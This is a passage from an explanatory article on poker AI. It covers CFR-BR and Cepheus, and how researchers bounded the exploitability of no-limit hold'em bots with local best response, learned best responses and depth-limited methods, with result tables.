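The 9,000-bucket model is no larger than the 10-bucket one because it doesn't record which buckets the hand was in earlier, which leaves room to describe the current hand in more detail. The team's proof does not cover models that omit this history, but CFR-BR worked well on them in practice. With CFR-BR, both models produced less exploitable strategies than ordinary CFR did with a model a hundred times larger. Even a model with two buckets per round produced a strategy that would fit on a floppy disk and was less exploitable, at 218 mbb/h, than five of the seven competition programs measured in 2011.

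These safer strategies did worse in matches. In the two smaller models, they lost to the CFR strategies from the same model by about 17 to 26 mbb/h. Some loss was expected, because a CFR strategy is close to an equilibrium of its model, so no other strategy that the model can express should beat it by much. CFR-BR gives up some of that strength to guard against opponents outside the model. The safer strategies also lost more than the CFR strategies did to Hyperborean's 2011 program, which used the much larger model.

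CFR-BR also gave researchers a better way to compare abstractions. In *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013) tested 12 ways of grouping hands, all producing models of almost the same size. Two of them gave CFR strategies with nearly identical exploitability, about 282 and 283 mbb/h, yet one beat the other by 25 mbb/h in direct play. With CFR-BR, exploitability fell to 65 mbb/h in the winner's abstraction and 84 in the loser's. The three abstractions with the lowest CFR-BR exploitability also took the top three places, in the same order, in matches between the CFR strategies.

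### Solving the game without abstraction

A program that solves the real game has no abstraction to cause pathologies or overfitting. The Alberta group and the independent programmer Oskari Tammelin did this for limit hold'em with Cepheus, which they announced in 2015. Bowling and colleagues report an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h, compared with 41 for the best abstracted strategy of 2012.

Cepheus used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR invented by Tammelin. In ordinary CFR, an action that does badly for a long time builds up a large negative regret, and the player will not try it again until later gains cancel that total. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the player returns to an action as soon as it proves useful. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues proved in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that CFR+ has the same kind of guarantee as CFR, and found it much faster in practice. They also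 compressed the stored numbers from 262 terabytes to about 11. The calculation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

Cepheus's strategy as dealer wins at least 87.7 mbb/h on average against any opponent, and its strategy in the other seat loses at most 89.7 mbb/h on average. If both players play perfectly, the dealer must therefore win between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h on average.

Because Cepheus is still slightly exploitable, Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved. Their test is whether someone could detect the remaining flaw in a lifetime of play. They imagine a player who uses a perfect best response for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to 61,320,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, the smallest average win that would stand out from luck at 95% confidence is

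1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

or about 1.05 mbb/h, slightly more than Cepheus would lose. On average, the player would finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but the standard deviation of the total is about 39,000. Cepheus would therefore have roughly a 6% chance of being ahead after 70 years against the worst possible opponent.

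## How exploitable were the best no-limit programs?

Four competition programs for no-limit hold'em would each have lost more than 3,000 mbb/h to a best response, over four times what they would lose by folding every hand. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, could not calculate the exact losses, so they found these lower bounds by playing against the programs.

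In the competition's no-limit game, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, and can choose from thousands of bet sizes at a single turn. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for the exact method used in limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling therefore wrote a program called local best response (LBR), which looks one action ahead to win as much as it can from a known strategy.

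### How LBR chooses an action

Like a best response, LBR has to allow for every hand the opponent might hold. At the start, it treats all 1,225 hands that the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each action by the opponent, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a hand ∝ old probability × probability that the strategy takes this action with that hand

LBR then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the opponent's range. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and raises with the strong one 80% of the time and with the weak one 20% of the time. After a raise, the probability of the strong hand goes from 50% to 80%. LBR can do this exactly, without grouping hands together, because there are few enough of them.

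LBR next calculates its chance of winning at a showdown by dealing every possible combination of the remaining public cards and comparing its hand with the opponent's range.

To value an action, LBR assumes that the opponent may fold immediately afterwards, but that otherwise both players will only check (pass without betting) or call until the end. Folding is worth zero, because the chips already in the pot are gone. The other values are

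value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

value of betting = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)]

where w is the chance of winning, c is the cost of calling, b is the number of chips that LBR adds beyond a call, f is the chance that the opponent folds to the bet, and w′ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold.

Suppose the pot is 4 big blinds, there is nothing to call and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 big blinds. A pot-sized bet would make half of the opponent's hands fold, but LBR would have only a 30% chance against the rest. The bet is worth

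0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 4) = 1.8

so LBR bets. It loses money on average when the opponent calls, but the folds more than make up for that. LBR makes the same calculation for every bet size on a list and picks the action with the highest value, or folds if no action is worth more than zero.

LBR plays by the rules of the game, so its average winnings, like any other opponent's, are only a lower bound on exploitability. A program that looked further ahead might win more.

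### Results against the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on a player who always calls. The best response waits for all the public cards and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50,000 mbb/h. LBR earned 34,000 because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, and later cards sometimes lowered that chance. When the researchers made it check or call through the first two rounds, it earned 49,000.

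They then tested Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 competition, and two versions of the Alberta group's Hyperborean. In each test, LBR played 100,000 hands in duplicate matches. The tests differed in which bets LBR could make and when. At most, it could choose from 56 bet sizes, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in.

| Bets available to LBR | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
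|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 sizes, in every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Program's own sizes, last two rounds | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Local best response (LBR) won at most 5,062 milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h) against Hyperborean 2013, 4,789 against Hyperborean 2014, 4,020 against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1, with margins of error of roughly 100 to 165. Even against an opponent that never bet or raised, Hyperborean 2013 lost more than it would have by folding every hand.

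Match results had not revealed losses this large. The top three programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb/h of one another in every one-on-one match. The winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8, is missing from the table because its developers could not support the test before the paper's deadline.

Act1 was the least exploited of the four programs, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. It may still have been more exploitable than Slumbot, because LBR's winnings are only a lower bound on a program's exploitability. When LBR could use all 56 bet sizes in every round, it won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

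### Which abstraction did the damage?

A no-limit program can lose money because it groups hands together (card abstraction) or because it mishandles bets that its model lacks. Lisý and Bowling separated these causes by limiting LBR to bets in the program's own betting abstraction, so the program never had to translate a bet from outside its model. Because CFR had come close to an equilibrium of that model, they attributed the losses to card abstraction.

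With its bets limited in this way, LBR still won 4,743 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2013, or 94% of its best result. It won 4,789 from Hyperborean 2014, slightly more than with the longer list, though the difference is within the margin of error. Lisý and Bowling did not know exactly which bets Slumbot and Act1 had in their models, but such models almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets. Using only those two sizes, LBR won 4,020 from Slumbot and 2,597 from Act1.

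Card abstraction therefore accounts for most of the weakness that LBR found, but a program without it can also be highly exploitable. Lisý and Bowling tested one that distinguished every possible hand but modeled only pot-sized and all-in bets, playing with 100 big blinds instead of 200.

| Opponent | Bets the opponent could make | Opponent's winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| LBR | Pot, all-in | −536 |
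| Full best response | Pot, all-in | 90 |
| LBR | Minimum, 2, 4 and 8 times the pot, all-in | 1,849 |
| LBR | 56 sizes, last two rounds | 2,403 |

The program lost little against the bet sizes it was designed to handle, but a few other sizes were enough to win heavily from it. In these tests, the program always translated a given bet size the same way. Choosing at random between nearby sizes made it less predictable, but LBR still won 1,981.

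### What a failed attack can show

The same tests show that LBR can badly underestimate a weakness. When limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, it lost 536 mbb/h to a program that a full best response with the same bets would have beaten by 90 mbb/h, so that test alone would have revealed nothing about the program's exploitability.

LBR assumes that betting will stop after its next action, which causes some of these failures. Extra options can therefore hurt LBR, though they can never hurt a true best response. Against Hyperborean 2013, LBR won 1,048 without betting and only 619 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round. It placed large bets too early, before it had learned much about the opponent's hand, or made the opponent fold before more chips had gone into the pot.

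Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, found a similar problem in Leduc hold'em. LBR could no longer profit against a strategy from 34 iterations of CFR, and it did worse as the iterations increased. A best response would at least break even against any of these strategies.

Bowling and colleagues designed DeepStack, a no-limit program announced in 2017, to avoid the weaknesses of programs that solve an abstraction in advance (Moravčík, Schmid et al., *DeepStack*, 2017). DeepStack stores no complete strategy. Each time it must act, it solves a small part of the game, starting from the actual cards and pot, and a neural network estimates what each hand would be worth beyond that part. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it calculates, but it never has to translate the opponent's bets into those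 sizes.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players and won 492 mbb/h, nearly ten times what a strong professional aims for. LBR found no weakness in it under a variety of settings and lost more than 350 mbb/h. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or finding its weaknesses requires a more sophisticated search.

The LBR test does not show which of these explanations is right, but it does show that DeepStack lacks the particular weaknesses through which the four competition programs lost thousands of mbb/h. LBR's loss of 350 mbb/h to DeepStack adds little, since LBR lost even more to the program with no card abstraction before LBR tried unfamiliar bets. The team also proved an upper limit on exploitability that shrinks as the network's estimates improve and the program calculates for longer. But the proof assumes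 that DeepStack considers every legal bet, so it does not cover the version that played the professionals.

### Learning a best response

A stronger attacker could replace LBR's assumptions about the rest of the hand with what it learns from experience. Timbers, Bard and colleagues, including Bowling, trained such attackers for several games in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022).

Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, finding a best response becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker searches by playing out sample continuations of the game. In poker, it begins each one by drawing a hand from the opponent's exact range, then uses the opponent's strategy to choose the opponent's actions. A neural network guides the search toward promising moves and estimates the value of positions where the search stops. The search results then train the network, which improves later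 searches.

The learned attacker won 90% of what a best response would win against a player who acts at random in limit hold'em, compared with 65% for LBR. LBR did slightly better against a player who always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand was exactly right in that case. The learned method needed far more computing power than LBR, about 130 specialised processors for each experiment.

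The amount of training an attacker needs also gives some idea of how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc hold'em, a player who always folds is almost exactly as exploitable as a strategy produced by seven rounds of CFR+, but the attacker needed more training to exploit the CFR+ strategy.

The method also works in games without hidden information. Timbers and colleagues trained two Go programs based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns board games through self-play. One learned to predict the final result of each game, and the other learned from its own predictions 25 moves later. The second program won about 77% of its matches against the first but was easier to attack. The attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the second program and 20% against the first.

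The programs were much more vulnerable than these figures indicated. The researchers then trained attackers in stages, first against opponents that searched only one continuation per move and eventually against opponents that searched the full 800. The attackers' win rate rose to about 90%.

In an earlier version of the paper, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) describe one weakness that an attacker found in a Go program. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and the program then passed, predicting a win. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones, and the program would have won. But the computer rules counted those stones, so the attacker won.

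In chess, the attacker beat a program trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers suspected that the attacker never won a game it could learn from. The longer-trained programs were not especially strong, so the failure is poor evidence that they were hard to exploit.

### Three attacks on Slumbot

Timbers and colleagues also trained an attacker against a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot, which they prepared with help from the program's author, Eric Jackson. The attacker won 1,259 mbb/h, far less than the 4,020 LBR won against the original. The gap is weak evidence of how the two methods compare, because the reconstruction played a different strategy.

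Milec and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running LBR on the reconstruction. They also tested their own method, a depth-limited best response, which finds the best reply to the opponent's known strategy over the next few actions. For later play, it uses estimates of what each hand would be worth if both players played perfectly from then on. If those estimates are exact, this method, unlike LBR, never earns less than perfect play would guarantee.

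| Method | Winnings from the reconstructed Slumbot (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Learned best response | 1,259 |
| LBR | 1,388 ± 150 |
| Depth-limited best response | 1,774 ± 137 |

All three attackers could make only pot-sized and all-in bets. Making LBR wait until the third round had worked very well against the original program, but it no longer helped. Each figure is a lower bound on the same program's exploitability, so the highest is the most informative. It is more than twice what a player would lose by folding every hand.

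The depth-limited method can use the same estimates against any opponent, while the learned method must train a new attacker for each one. Looking further ahead usually helped in Leduc hold'em, but not always. An attacker that exploits an early mistake may end the hand before the opponent can make a larger one.

### No-limit programs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely on lower bounds and matches to evaluate no-limit programs. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, used both to test a program that learned through four days of self-play. It has no card abstraction and can bet any amount instead of choosing from a fixed list of sizes. Over 900,000 hands against a newer version of Slumbot, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h, which is statistically a tie.

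They also report a "local best response value" of −1,623 ± 159 mbb/h for the program. If this is LBR's result, the attack failed and gives no useful lower bound on the program's exploitability. If it is the program's result, the program lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. The graph's caption describes performance against different opponents, which favours the second reading. Either way, the tie with Slumbot does not show that the program is hard to exploit.

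In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), the same three researchers measured exact exploitability in small games, but in large ones they had to use matches, which they call an imperfect substitute. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used trained attackers to test Solly, a program for another bluffing game, Liar's Poker. The attackers won about 1 unit per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones, which suggests that training made Solly harder to exploit.

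Some researchers treat Slumbot as a stand-in for perfect play. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) calls it "near-GTO", or close to game-theory-optimal (equilibrium) play. The attacks on the reconstructed version give reason to doubt that description. In the paper, nine language models each played only 100 hands against Slumbot. GPT-5-mini won an average of 2,355 mbb/h, while the larger GPT-5 lost 730. Moravčík and colleagues warn that even 80,000 hands may not be enough to distinguish two no-limit players of considerably different skill, so these results cannot show which model played better.
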